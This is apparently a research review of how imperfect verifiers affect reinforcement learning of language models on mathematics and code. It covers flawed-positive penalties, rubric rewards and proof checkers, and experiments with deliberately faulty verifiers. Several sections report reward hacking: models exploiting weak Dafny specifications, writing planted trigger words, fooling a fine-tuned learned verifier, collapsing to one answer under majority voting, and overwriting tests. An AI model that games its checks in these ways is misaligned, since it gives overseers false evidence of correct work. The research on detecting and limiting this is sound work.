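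Ding and colleagues conclude that answer rewards keep the share of flawed solutions up by reinforcing flawed reasoning. A change in the mix of problems the model solves could have the same effect. As the model improves, it starts to reach right answers on problems it had never solved, and its reasoning on those problems is the most likely to be flawed.

In a first trial, Qwen3-32B checked solutions that reached the right answer during training, and any it judged flawed got the same reward as a wrong answer. The model being trained improved more slowly at first than with rewards based only on the final answer, but later scored clearly higher on AIME 2024. Ding and colleagues therefore describe flawed positives, which are solutions that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning, as stepping stones that help a model until it can write sound solutions and hold it back after that.

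### A penalty that starts as a smaller reward

FAPO is meant to keep the early benefit and remove the later harm. Its reward is

R = 1 for a sound solution

R = 1 − λ for a right answer with flawed reasoning

R = −1 for a wrong answer.

The default is λ = 1, so a flawed positive gets a reward of 0. The 4-billion-parameter judge described earlier labels the flawed positives, and GRPO then normalises the rewards within each group of eight solutions as usual. The table shows the calculation for two invented groups, one typical of early training and one of late training.

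| | Early: 1 sound, 2 flawed, 5 wrong | Late: 5 sound, 2 flawed, 1 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer reward: each sound solution | +1.29 | +0.38 |
| Answer reward: each flawed positive | +1.29 | +0.38 |
| Answer reward: each wrong answer | −0.77 | −2.65 |
| FAPO: each sound solution | +2.12 | +0.71 |
| FAPO: each flawed positive | +0.71 | −0.71 |
| FAPO: each wrong answer | −0.71 | −2.12 |

In the early group, FAPO still makes flawed positives more likely, though less strongly than sound solutions. In the late group, it makes them less likely. The effect reverses because GRPO compares each reward with the group's average, which is (sound − wrong)/8 when flawed positives count as 0. A flawed positive is above this average when wrong answers outnumber sound solutions, and below it when the reverse is true. Flawed positives can therefore become more likely even when most answers are right. For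 example, a group with two sound, three flawed and three wrong solutions has five right answers, but its average is −0.125.

For other values of λ, the sign changes when the ratio of sound to wrong solutions passes 2/λ − 1. A larger λ lowers this threshold, so the penalty starts earlier.

FAPO also works on problems where every answer is right, which plain GRPO can no longer learn from. If six solutions are sound and two are flawed, each sound solution gets an advantage of +0.58 and each flawed one gets −1.73.

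However, the default penalty has no effect on the hardest problems, where no solution in the group is sound. If a group has three flawed positives and five wrong answers, the rewards are 0 and −1 instead of 1 and −1. Normalisation removes this difference, so each flawed positive gets a normalised reward of +1.29, as it would with an answer check. A lone flawed positive among seven wrong answers still gets the maximum of +2.65. Only the full penalty of the first trial, which treats flawed positives as wrong answers, would stop training from reinforcing flawed positives in these groups. It would also leave the groups with no learning signal, which may explain the slow start in that trial.

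A different method, *FaithRL* (2026), avoids the problem by discarding the positive signal from any right answer whose reasoning fails a check, so flawed positives are neither reinforced nor penalised. It also points out that answer rewards make the opposite mistake when they penalise sound reasoning that ends in a slip.

### Scores and flaws after training

The main FAPO experiment trained Qwen2.5-32B on mathematics problems twice, with and without the penalty.

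| Test | Answer reward | FAPO |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 38.9% | 42.4% |
| AIME 2025 | 29.5% | 33.5% |
| AMC | 85.0% | 91.6% |
| MATH | 72.8% | 74.6% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 28.6% | 33.6% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 51.0% | 53.1% |

FAPO did better on all six tests, by an average of 3.8 points. Ding and colleagues give no error bars, so a gain of 2 points on a single test would mean little, but gains on all six are good evidence for premise 4. The solutions did not get longer, and the judge added less than 20% to the training time.

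The share of flawed solutions also fell. Measured with Qwen3-32B, it went from 15.5% to 7.1% on AIME 2024, from 10.9% to 1.7% on AIME 2025, and from 45.7% to 42.0% on GPQA-Diamond. These measurements are likely to be biased towards FAPO, because Qwen3-32B also labelled the data that trained FAPO's own judge. The researchers also read 20 correct answers per test from each model. They found flaws in 15 of 60 solutions from the answer-rewarded model and 9 of 60 from the FAPO model. This manual check also found fewer flaws with FAPO, but chance could easily produce a gap of that size.

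Fewer flaws may not fully explain the higher scores. On GPQA-Diamond, accuracy rose although the share of flawed solutions hardly changed. FAPO also gets a learning signal from groups in which every answer is right, which could help even if the judge's verdicts were mediocre. However, one comparison suggests that the verdicts do matter. The gains were smaller when Ding and colleagues replaced their judge with the model it was trained from, which often flags trivial faults.

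The evidence that flawed positives are useful early on is weaker. Ding and colleagues tried three values of λ with the 7-billion-parameter model:

| Penalty | Flawed positives lose once the ratio of sound to wrong solutions exceeds | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | Never | 32.1 |
| λ = 2/3 | 2 | 34.6 |
| λ = 1 | 1 | 36.8 |
| λ = 4/3 | 1/2 | 39.6 |

Runs in which the penalty took effect earlier had better results. The table has no run with the full penalty (λ = 2), so making the penalty harsher may stop helping at some point. But there is no sign in these runs that leniency raises the final score, and its only benefit may be a faster start.

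Ding and colleagues' explanation for the smoother late training also has a problem. They argue that FAPO shrinks the advantages of right answers once sound solutions outnumber wrong ones by more than three to one. The late group in the first table has a ratio of five to one, but the penalty raises the advantage of each sound solution from 0.38 to 0.71. The penalty does increase the standard deviation of the rewards, as they say, but it also lowers the average reward, which has a larger effect here. Training was smoother in their runs, but probably for another reason.

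### Rewards from problem-specific marking schemes

In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Yuan and colleagues replaced the answer check with a reward model that marks each solution out of 10 against a rubric, a marking scheme written for that problem. This is closer than FAPO to the loop that Wang and colleagues criticised, because a learned score determines what the model is trained towards.

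Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the rubrics. Its instructions included a worked example for a proof that four given points form a square, with 1 point for stating a strategy, 6 for establishing enough properties, and 3 for drawing the conclusion. A solution that shows only that the four sides are equal loses points, because the shape could still be a rhombus. Rubrics also had to be fair to any valid method, whether it uses sides, angles or diagonals. Yuan and colleagues dropped problems on which Gemini's answer differed from the reference, which left about 9,000.

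Gemini then marked a range of solutions against the rubrics, and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model learned to predict the marks. If the predicted mark is s and Gemini's is s*, the reward for the prediction is

1 − |s − s*|/10.

The resulting model detected flawed positives better than an existing process reward model (F1 of 0.69 against 0.38). The reasoning was flawed in 98% of the right answers it marked 0, and in 18% of those it gave the full mark of 10.

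Yuan and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 200 steps with each reward, using PPO, an older algorithm similar to GRPO. The table gives pass@1024 on AIME 2024, with Gemini 2.5 Pro grading the reasoning.

| Reward in training | Right answer | Right answer and accepted reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Answer check | 57.9% | 26.7% |
| Rubric reward model | 83.9% | 62.6% |

Ordinary accuracy rose by 26 points even though the reward no longer depended directly on the answer, so the sounder training did more than make solutions tidier. The rubric-trained model was also ahead on the other three benchmarks, regardless of the number of attempts.

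The experiment does not isolate the effect of soundness as well as FAPO does. A mark out of 10 gives partial credit to failed solutions, so it contains more information than a right-or-wrong reward. The rubrics also pass on some of Gemini's knowledge of how to solve each problem. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that they could not separate the value of the rubrics from the strength of the model that wrote them.

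### When one model sets the standard and marks the results

Gemini wrote the rubrics, graded the training data for the reward model and judged the final solutions. The trained model could therefore have learned to write solutions that Gemini rates highly instead of learning to reason more soundly. Human annotators also graded solutions with correct answers from both models, with four solutions per problem, which allows a partial check.

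| Reward in training | Right answers | Sound | Flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer check | 403 | 251 | 152 (38%) |
| Rubric reward model | 457 | 304 | 153 (33%) |

Gemini did not seem biased towards the rubric-trained model. It wrongly accepted 1 of that model's 153 flawed solutions and 8 of the other model's 152, and it wrongly rejected about a sixth of the sound solutions from each model.

But the human labels show a much smaller improvement in reasoning than the headline figures do. The rubric-trained model wrote 53 more sound solutions and almost the same number of flawed ones. Its share of flawed solutions was only 4 percentage points lower, a difference that could be due to chance. This may be partly because its additional right answers came from harder problems, where flaws are more common. It also wrote longer solutions, which leave more room for harmless slips.

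The paper's best-known result is a 71% fall in miracle steps, from 175 to 50. Neglected preconditions fell from 232 to 113 and unverified assumptions from 213 to 167, while errors that do not affect the answer, the least serious of these flaws, rose from 67 to 118. This shift is encouraging, but the counts leave out every solution that Gemini gave full marks under the rubric. The rubric-trained model presumably earned full marks more often, so the exclusion would hide more of its flaws and exaggerate the fall.

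The figures for 1,024 attempts are also sensitive to occasional grading mistakes, because a problem counts as solved if even one solution is accepted. Gemini accepted about 3% of the solutions that humans found flawed. If a model writes 20 flawed solutions with right answers to a problem and no sound ones, the chance that Gemini accepts at least one is about 45%, assuming independent errors. Such mistakes probably account for some of both the 62.6% and the 26.7%.

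*Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning* (2026) penalises a model for being confident of its answer before it has reasoned its way there. This confidence can be measured from the model itself, so the reward needs no judge of reasoning. On hard versions of the Countdown arithmetic game, accuracy was 42 points higher than with ordinary reinforcement learning, or 3.2 times as high, and reasoning flaws fell by 48 points. Pass@64 on AIME rose by 6.6 points. The reward did not come from the models that counted the flaws, so the fall in flaws is harder to dismiss as the result of training and evaluation sharing a standard.

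### A reward for the fraction of correct steps

A model can exploit finer-grained rewards in more ways. Ding and colleagues also tried scoring each solution by the proportion of its steps that came before the first detected error. A ten-step solution with its first error at step eight would score 0.7. The model could instead write only four steps that it was likely to get right, ending with the answer, and score 1 if the judge found no error.

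The model similarly learned to write the steps it was highly confident in and leave out the uncertain ones. The reward had therefore produced jumps in reasoning, one of the flaws it was meant to prevent. Accuracy at first improved faster than with plain answer rewards, then stalled.

A penalty on the whole solution gives a model less reason to leave out doubtful steps, provided that the judge treats a missing step as a flaw. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) keeps step scores but applies them only when the final answer is right. When the answer is wrong, every token gets the same penalty. The method also cuts a solution off at the first unfaithful sentence and has the model continue from the valid part, so that training includes a repaired version of the bad step. A model could still avoid a low score for a doubtful sentence by not writing it.

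### Verifiers that grade whole proofs

*DeepSeekMath-V2*, the proof-writing model described earlier, gets its reward from a trained verifier. Shao and colleagues also had the model assess its own proof. The reward, for output in the required format, is

R = 0.76s + 0.24(1 − |s′ − s|)m,

where s is the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the score the model gave itself, and m is the quality of its self-assessment. All three lie between 0 and 1. A worthless proof that the model presents as perfect earns 0. The same proof with an accurate account of its faults earns 0.24, and a perfect proof with an accurate assessment earns 1. Shao and colleagues added the second term because the model tended to declare its proofs correct even when the verifier easily found errors.

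They also kept retraining the verifier, since a better generator makes errors that are harder to find. For each new proof, the verifier wrote many separate analyses, and further checks tested whether the reported faults were real. A proof got the lowest score that any analysis gave it if the checks confirmed enough analyses at that score, and full marks if they confirmed no faults. In the last two rounds, these labels replaced all human labels. The labels agreed well with experts' judgments in spot checks, but if every analysis misses a flaw, the proof enters the training data as sound and the next verifier learns to accept it.

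With a large search at test time, the model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. Mathematicians graded these proofs, so the scores do not depend on the verifier's grades. The results show that training with a learned judge of soundness can produce a very strong model, but not how much the judge adds, because there was no matching run with answer rewards.

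*QED-Nano*, a 4-billion-parameter model, better shows the effect on ordinary accuracy. Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) first trained it to imitate proofs by DeepSeekMath-V2, then used reinforcement learning (GRPO) with 7-point rubrics written by Gemini 3 Pro. A 20-billion-parameter OpenAI model graded its proofs during training.

| Stage | IMO-ProofBench | ProofBench | IMO-AnswerBench |
|---|---|---|---|
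| Original model | 20.4% | 19.5% | 55.8% |
| After imitation | 39.5% | 33.3% | 57.5% |
| After reinforcement learning | 40.0% | 44.9% | 67.5% |

The last column scores only final answers. Reinforcement learning raised this score by 10 points, although the model had trained on proofs rather than answer-only questions. This fits premise 4, but rewarding correct final answers on equally hard problems might have raised it as much.

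Gemini 3 Pro graded the two proof tests, so it again supplied both the rubrics and the grades. An experienced human evaluator read a sample of proofs and found no clear attempts to exploit the grader, though it was occasionally a little too generous. The evaluator's grade differed greatly from Gemini's on only one proof, a computation-heavy solution to an IMO problem, which the evaluator rejected for an algebraic error and too many gaps. The evaluator also found that the original model's proofs often contained obvious flaws, such as circular reasoning, and attributed them to that model's earlier training for final answers.

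Developers now often run a verifier several times and accept a proof only if it passes every time. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) uses eight runs, with a verifier trained by reinforcement learning to give sound criticisms as well as correct verdicts. If a single run misses a subtle flaw 70% of the time, eight independent runs all miss it only 6% of the time. However, a sound proof with a 95% chance of passing each run has only a 66% chance of passing all eight. The benefit depends on the runs being independent, since repeated runs will not catch a flaw that the verifier can never detect.

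NVIDIA's entry for the 2026 IMO met this limit. Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, trained one version of the 550-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Ultra with a reward much like that of DeepSeekMath-V2, but without the self-assessment term. Their system accepted a proof only if all 16 verdicts gave it full marks. It scored 30 of 42 points, one above the gold-medal threshold, with full marks on four problems and one point on each of the other two.

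The system's own verifiers and a separate jury of models each estimated about 32 points. Both gave too much credit to the two failed proofs, an error that Moshkov and colleagues call a shared blind spot. The overestimate is small, and the verifiers were right about the other four problems. But these errors matter more for training than for the total score, because they were on problems the system could not solve. Those are the problems where training could improve the model most and where there are the fewest sound proofs to reward.

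### Formal proof checkers

A proof assistant such as Lean removes the need for a judge. The model writes the proof in a formal language, and a program checks every step by fixed rules. A proof with an invalid step does not compile, so no accepted proof is flawed. This is the limiting case of a strict verifier, in which rewarding the result also rewards the reasoning.

When only complete, correct proofs are rewarded, a proof with one wrong step receives no reward, and early in training a model may write no complete proof at all. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) therefore adds a reward for each tactic, the command that carries out one step of a Lean proof. Once one tactic fails, the later ones count as failed too. Unlike labels from sampled continuations, Lean's checks reliably show whether a step is valid, but a valid step may not help complete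 the proof.

Formal checking covers only what the model can express formally. *VeriLogic* (2026) uses Lean to train a model on logic questions and lets it repair a rejected proof up to three times using Lean's error messages. If no proof compiles, the system falls back on the answer suggested by its written reasoning, without a formal guarantee.

The formal statement can also be wrong, because Lean checks that a proof establishes the statement, not that the statement means what its author intended. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, found this problem with Dafny, a programming language whose verifier proves that a program meets a written specification. Reinforcement learning raised the verified reward from 2.2% to 58.1%, but models had learned to exploit weak specifications instead of writing the intended programs. For example,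 if the specification of a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. This is an accepted error rather than a flawed positive, because the proof is valid, and a stricter check of the reasoning would not catch it.

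## Experiments in which wrong results are rewarded

The cleanest causal tests of how false positives affect training use wrong results, such as a wrong sum or a broken program that the verifier accepts. Researchers can introduce these errors with a few lines of code and count them with a program, whereas finding flawed reasoning requires reading the solution.

GRPO depends only on the reward, so it treats a flawed positive exactly like an accepted error with the same reward. Findings from these tests about whether a rewarded habit spreads, or when the learning signal runs out, should therefore also apply to flawed positives, with "sound" in place of "correct". The size of the damage does not carry over, because a flawed positive still has to reach the right answer, while a model rewarded for wrong answers can stop solving problems altogether.

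### Random errors

A random error does not depend on anything in the model's solution except whether it was right. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on 374 problems from MBPP, a set of basic Python tasks with three tests each, and randomly flipped test results. In their main runs, a flip reversed every result for a problem, so all the passing programs failed and all the failing ones passed. Without noise, the model scored 0.890, which is roughly the average share of tests passed on other problems. The score stayed within 1 point of that at flip rates up to 20%, was about 2 points lower at 30%, and dropped substantially at 40%.

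Gupta and Joshi cite this work as evidence that training tolerates up to 15% noise, but Plesner and colleagues, who had three to six runs per setting, decline to name a threshold. Their 95% interval at 20% noise extends from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

Flipping a whole group is also a mild kind of noise. It reverses the sign of every advantage in the group, so with flip probability p the expected advantage is

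(1 − p)·A + p·(−A) = (1 − 2p)·A.

At 30% noise, the average training update still points in the right direction, with 40% of its normal strength. When all the rewards in a group are flipped together, a group in which every program fails becomes one in which every program passes, and GRPO learns nothing from either. Independent flips are worse for groups in which every program fails. If each of eight failing programs has a 10% chance of a flip, there is a 57% chance that at least one is marked as passing, and a program that is the only one marked as passing gets the maximum advantage of +2.65.

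The results at 10% noise fit this account:

| What each flip reverses | Final score, Qwen3 8B | Final score, GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| No flips | 0.884 | 0.884 |
| All results for a problem | 0.883 | 0.895 |
| One test, for all programs | 0.881 | 0.869 |
| All tests, for one program | 0.863 | 0.835 |
| One test, for one program | 0.852 | 0.864 |

Most of these settings had only one or two runs, so the differences between neighbouring rows mean little.

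Other researchers found larger losses. According to Gupta and Joshi, El Mansouri and colleagues' models lost between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending on the model, when rewards were flipped independently. Those runs had a fixed length, a penalty for moving away from the original model, and no clipping rule. Restoring the clipping recovered about 6 points in a short test, so the training setup caused part of the loss. In experiments by Cai and colleagues, a small Llama model trained on noisy rewards without their correction fell from 73.9% to 43.9% on ARC-Challenge, a test outside the training task.

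Wrong reference answers are a different kind of noise because they reward the same wrong answer every time. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), Zhu and Kang argue that some of the labels treated as wrong in earlier tests of robustness were right. They collected answers from a model that had been marked wrong to use as labels, rechecked them, and found that 16.4% were correct. Gupta and Joshi report that with the rechecked labels, average accuracy on five mathematics tests fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the labels were wrong and by 9.8 points when all were. Cai and colleagues' correction did not help here, even with the true error rates.

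These labels come from errors that the model already makes, so it can earn the reward without learning anything new. An arbitrary wrong answer would seldom match any of the model's solutions, so the group would usually provide no training signal. Flawed positives resemble the labels drawn from the model's errors, since the model also tends to produce them already and they earn the reward whenever they recur.

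### Planted rules in an arithmetic task

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) tested verifier errors that depend on what the model writes. The models had to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can generate such problems without limit and check every answer, so the researchers always knew the true accuracy. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps with a variant of GRPO and planted one error in the verifier for each run.

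The table shows accuracy on 500 new problems. Before training, the models got 20.6% and 16.2%.

| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
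| Accepts any solution containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any solution containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors and wrongful rejections mainly delayed training. A model can learn to avoid wrongful rejections if some form of right answer still passes. In an extreme case, the verifier rejected every answer in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to write English that the language detector misclassified. Both then improved at arithmetic, though later than usual.

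The next two rules caused a plateau. When the verifier accepted any answer within 10%, the models soon learned to get that close. By about step 50, it accepted nearly all their remaining wrong answers. All the solutions to a problem then earned the same reward, so the reward no longer pushed the models from nearly right answers to right ones. The same happened under the second rule once every solution contained "Certainly".

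Despite the plateau, the Qwen model trained with the "Certainly" rule could still solve almost as many of the problems as the model trained with the perfect verifier, though less reliably. It solved 90.0% of them at least once in 16 attempts, compared with 91.0% for the other model.

"Python" caused a collapse because it encouraged the models to write code, which they could not run, and then invent its output. For the sum above, one model gave −33.054 instead of 79.637. Because the verifier accepted every such solution, invented output earned a higher reward than careful arithmetic that ended in a mistake. "Certainly" does not conflict with the task in this way, because the model can still do the arithmetic after that opening word.

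### Why the error rate does not predict the outcome

To find out which phrases do harm, Egashira and colleagues defined the conditional advantage of a phrase t as

C(t) = the average of A*(y) over the solutions y that contain t,

where A* is the advantage that a perfect verifier would give. C(t) is positive if solutions with the phrase are right more often than the others to the same problem. The researchers then trained about 60 models, each with a verifier that accepted any solution containing a particular three-word phrase. Four of the results show the pattern:

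| Phrase | Frequency before training | C(t) | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

Rewarding phrases associated with right answers led to a plateau. "Reason step by" appears mostly when the model repeats the instructions instead of solving the problem, and rewarding the phrase made this repetition the model's usual behaviour. "Let me verify" is also associated with wrong answers, but it was rarer at the start, and the reward for right answers made it rarer still before the model could learn to exploit it.

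A verifier's average error rate, measured before training, does not show how its errors will affect training. The researchers narrowed one rule so that the verifier accepted near misses only above the right answer, or only below it. The verifier then accepted fewer wrong answers, but the outcome was worse, especially for OLMo, probably because the narrower rule pushed answers consistently too high or too low. When "python" triggered acceptance only half the time, the models did not exploit it and training was almost normal.

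Using a perfect verifier at every tenth step was enough to turn the plateaus into delays. Preventing the "python" collapse required one at every second step, and even then most models kept the rewarded habit and learned to combine it with correct work.

The pattern held across three repetitions and in a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. But the task is very simple, and the researchers chose rules that a model could easily learn to trigger. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so the same rule had no effect on it.

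### Real test suites with gaps

A real verifier's errors may be much harder to exploit. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* tests this with MBPP, which has about three tests per task and so lets some wrong programs pass. MBPP+ adds about 105 tests per task. The author trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 tasks with either the original tests or the extra tests as the reward, doing five runs of 400 steps with each reward and keeping everything else the same. The author then used the extra tests to score the resulting models on 292 other tasks.

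Before collecting the data, the author preregistered the method for the main comparison and the largest tolerable loss, 1.5 points. The models trained with the extra tests finished 0.20 points ahead of those trained with only the weak tests, and the upper bound of the one-sided 95% interval for this difference was 0.75 points. Because that bound was below 1.5 points, the weak tests met the preregistered criterion.

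The criterion was loose, however, because training added only about 2 points to accuracy on these tasks. The upper bound rules out a large absolute loss from the weak tests, but they could still have removed more than a third of the gain.

The training reward was 8.37 points higher with the original, weaker tests, but almost none of this difference appeared on new tasks. A developer who watched only the reward would have greatly overestimated the benefit of training with those tests.

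About 15% of the programs that passed the original tests failed the extra ones. The author examined all 2,821 of these programs and judged 47.6% of them truly wrong, with a 95% interval of 36.4% to 60.5%. The others failed for reasons such as faulty extra tests or inputs that the task did not allow. Earlier versions of the audit rules gave 68.8% and then 59.9%, so the figure depends on how carefully the auditor looks for other reasons a program might have failed. On the final figure, about 7% of the rewarded programs were truly wrong, which is a fairly low rate.

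Two other small models, from DeepSeek and Meta, had similar or higher shares of wrong code among their false positives, at 45.4% and 62.8%.

### Selection of existing errors

The paper suggests that the weak tests selected errors the models already made rather than teaching them to exploit gaps in the tests. Several observations fit this reading. False positives made up 14.5% of accepted programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. On the task with the most persistent failures, all 55 wrong programs were different, so the model had not converged on one trick. The untrained models also made the same recurring mistakes, and for 9 of the 11, the wrong output was at least as common among their falsely accepted programs as it was after training.

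In 11.9% of the groups with at least one accepted program, every accepted program failed the extra tests, so GRPO reinforced only false positives. Even so, Rad and colleagues' theory predicts that wrong solutions will not take over, because the tests used for the reward are more likely to accept a correct program than a wrong one.

A longer experiment ran the DeepSeek and Llama models for 800 steps, with three runs per version, and again found no growth in false positives. This is good evidence that false positives did not grow in the DeepSeek model. The evidence for Llama is weaker because the test would miss a four-point rise about 63% of the time.

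These experiments used very short programs and models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. A more capable model might identify what the tests don't check, and a weak test suite can miss more in a long program. The results are therefore little evidence about leading coding models.

The author sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. These counts predicted where the reward would go wrong during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. The 18 worst tasks out of 250 produced about half of all the false positives, so a developer could remove many of these errors by repairing a few test suites.

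### Learned verifiers that a model can exploit

The words that Egashira and colleagues planted imitate a known weakness of learned verifiers, which can respond to superficial features of a text. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, show how this weakness can affect real training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems with known answers. A set of rules checked each answer first, and a language model reviewed those that the rules rejected. The review was meant to accept right answers in unusual formats, since the rules rejected about 14% of right answers in one test.

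| Verifier | Best average accuracy | Exploited in training? |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 55.0% | No |
| Rules, then a general 1.5-billion-parameter model | 57.3% | No |
| Rules, then the same model fine-tuned to verify answers | 55.6% | Yes |

On a fixed set of solutions, the fine-tuned verifier recognised 62% of the right answers that the rules had missed, up from 49% before fine-tuning, and its acceptances were more often correct. When the verifier was used in training, its reward followed the true reward for about 450 steps, then rose sharply while the true reward fell. The model had found outputs that the verifier accepted although they contained no real solution. The accuracy in the table is from the best point of the run, before the true reward fell.

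A fixed test set contains ordinary solutions, but reinforcement learning keeps changing the solutions in whatever direction raises the reward, so it can reach outputs that the test set doesn't cover. The general model used as a verifier without fine-tuning had similar weaknesses when the researchers probed it directly, but the model in training never exploited them. A run without exploitation is therefore only weak evidence that a verifier is robust.

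Another verifier, trained to give a verdict without writing out any reasoning first, was much more reliable. Its reward stayed within 0.004 of the true reward throughout training. Huang and colleagues suggest that misleading text has more opportunity to influence the verdict when the verifier writes an explanation first.

Plesner and colleagues saw a similar divergence with programs. They replaced the tests with a judge, a model that predicted whether each test would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the trained model reached a score of 0.871, close to the 0.900 it reached with real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the score peaked at 0.704 after 39 steps, then declined while the judge's reward kept rising. They did only one run per judge, and the judges differed in more than size.

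Process reward models can fail in the same way. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Agrawal and colleagues in which a process reward model supplied the whole reward, and a small model's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 71.1% to 31.2%. Agrawal and colleagues avoided this exploitation of the reward model by using it only when every solution in the group had failed. The answer check in the pipeline that Wang and colleagues discuss gives similar protection against wrong answers, but not against flawed positives, which reach the right answer through flawed reasoning.

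### Majority votes that end in collapse

When there is no answer key, the model's own most common answer can be used in its place. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-Math-7B write 32 solutions to each problem and rewarded those that gave the most common answer. On two of three training sets, this worked about as well as training with the true answers. On the third and hardest, DAPO, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps at about 75% of the accuracy that training with true answers eventually reached, and then collapsed. By the end, the model wrote nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem.

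That behaviour earns the maximum reward, because if all 32 solutions give the same answer, they all agree with the majority, whatever the problem was.

The early success is harder to explain, since the majority is often wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite a run in which only 37% of the majority answers were right at the start, yet 92% of the rewards were correct. This can happen when the wrong answers mostly differ from one another. Suppose the most common answer is wrong and appears in 4 of 32 solutions, while only 1 solution is right. Those 4 are rewarded and the right one isn't, so 5 rewards are incorrect. The other 27 solutions are wrong and get no reward, so about 84% of the rewards are correct. If training later brings all 32 solutions to the same wrong answer, every reward is incorrect.

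He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, give the mathematics behind this drift. Let p be the probability of the majority answer and β the strength of a penalty for moving away from the current model. The best response to the reward changes p to

p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

With β = 1, the probability of a majority answer rises from 40% to 64%, then 83%, then 93%. Real updates move it in the same direction, but by less at each step. As long as the majority answer stays the same, its probability approaches 1 whether or not it is right.

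Under this formula, the ratio of sound to flawed solutions among those with the majority answer doesn't change. Even when that answer is right, majority voting doesn't remove the solutions that reach it through flawed reasoning.

He and colleagues compared majority voting with four rewards based on the model's confidence, using Qwen3-1.7B-Base. All five raised accuracy at first and lowered it later, though in different ways. One led to very short solutions and two to repetitive text. They tuned the training settings extensively, but even the most stable settings ended in collapse after about 1,000 steps.

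They also trained the model on single problems with one of the confidence rewards. In 22 of 25 cases, training only strengthened the answer that the model already preferred, right or wrong. In another test, they trained it on each of six problems for which the highest-reward solution was mostly wrong. It still learned to solve two other problems that it had previously got wrong. Rewarding wrong answers on one problem can therefore help on another, probably by making the model more consistently use reasoning that it already tends to use.

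Shafayat and colleagues found three ways to avoid or delay the collapse. The first is to stop training early, using a small set of problems with known answers to find when performance peaks. The second is to take the majority answers from the original model and keep them fixed, so that the model cannot change its own labels during training. The third is to train on the easiest third of the problems, where the majority answer is more often right.

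### What reconciles the results

The experiments disagree less than their titles suggest, because they test different kinds of error. Gupta and Joshi conclude that what matters most is whether a model can find an error and reproduce it. Random flips give the model no error to reproduce. Gaps in MBPP's tests do give it one, but each gap lets particular wrong programs pass on only one task, so a habit learned from it may well fail on the next. Writing the word "python", exploiting a weakness in a learned verifier and giving a fixed answer under majority voting all earn reward on nearly every problem, so each success makes the model more likely to repeat the behaviour on other problems.

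The starting frequency also matters, and imitation can raise it. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Khalifa and colleagues in which models could earn reward by overwriting the tests. Six models first imitated another model's solutions, only 1.2% of which contained this exploit. Two of the six began to use it within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed. Without the imitation stage, two of eight models learned the exploit, and their performance levelled off. Few models were tested, but the results suggest that a few bad examples in an imitation stage can have a larger effect once reinforcement learning follows.

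A problem can also go unnoticed if training is too short. Huang and colleagues' verifier looked reliable for 450 steps, and training with majority voting matched training with true answers for several hundred steps. The main runs with MBPP's weak tests stopped at 400 steps, so the 800-step runs are important to that paper's conclusion.

By the same reasoning, some flawed positives should spread further than others. Choosing the numbers from 1 to 10 because they add up to 55 helps on only one problem. Testing three cases and assuming the pattern holds, or assuming that the best shape is the symmetrical one, earns the reward on many contest problems, so these habits are the most likely to become more common under an answer check.
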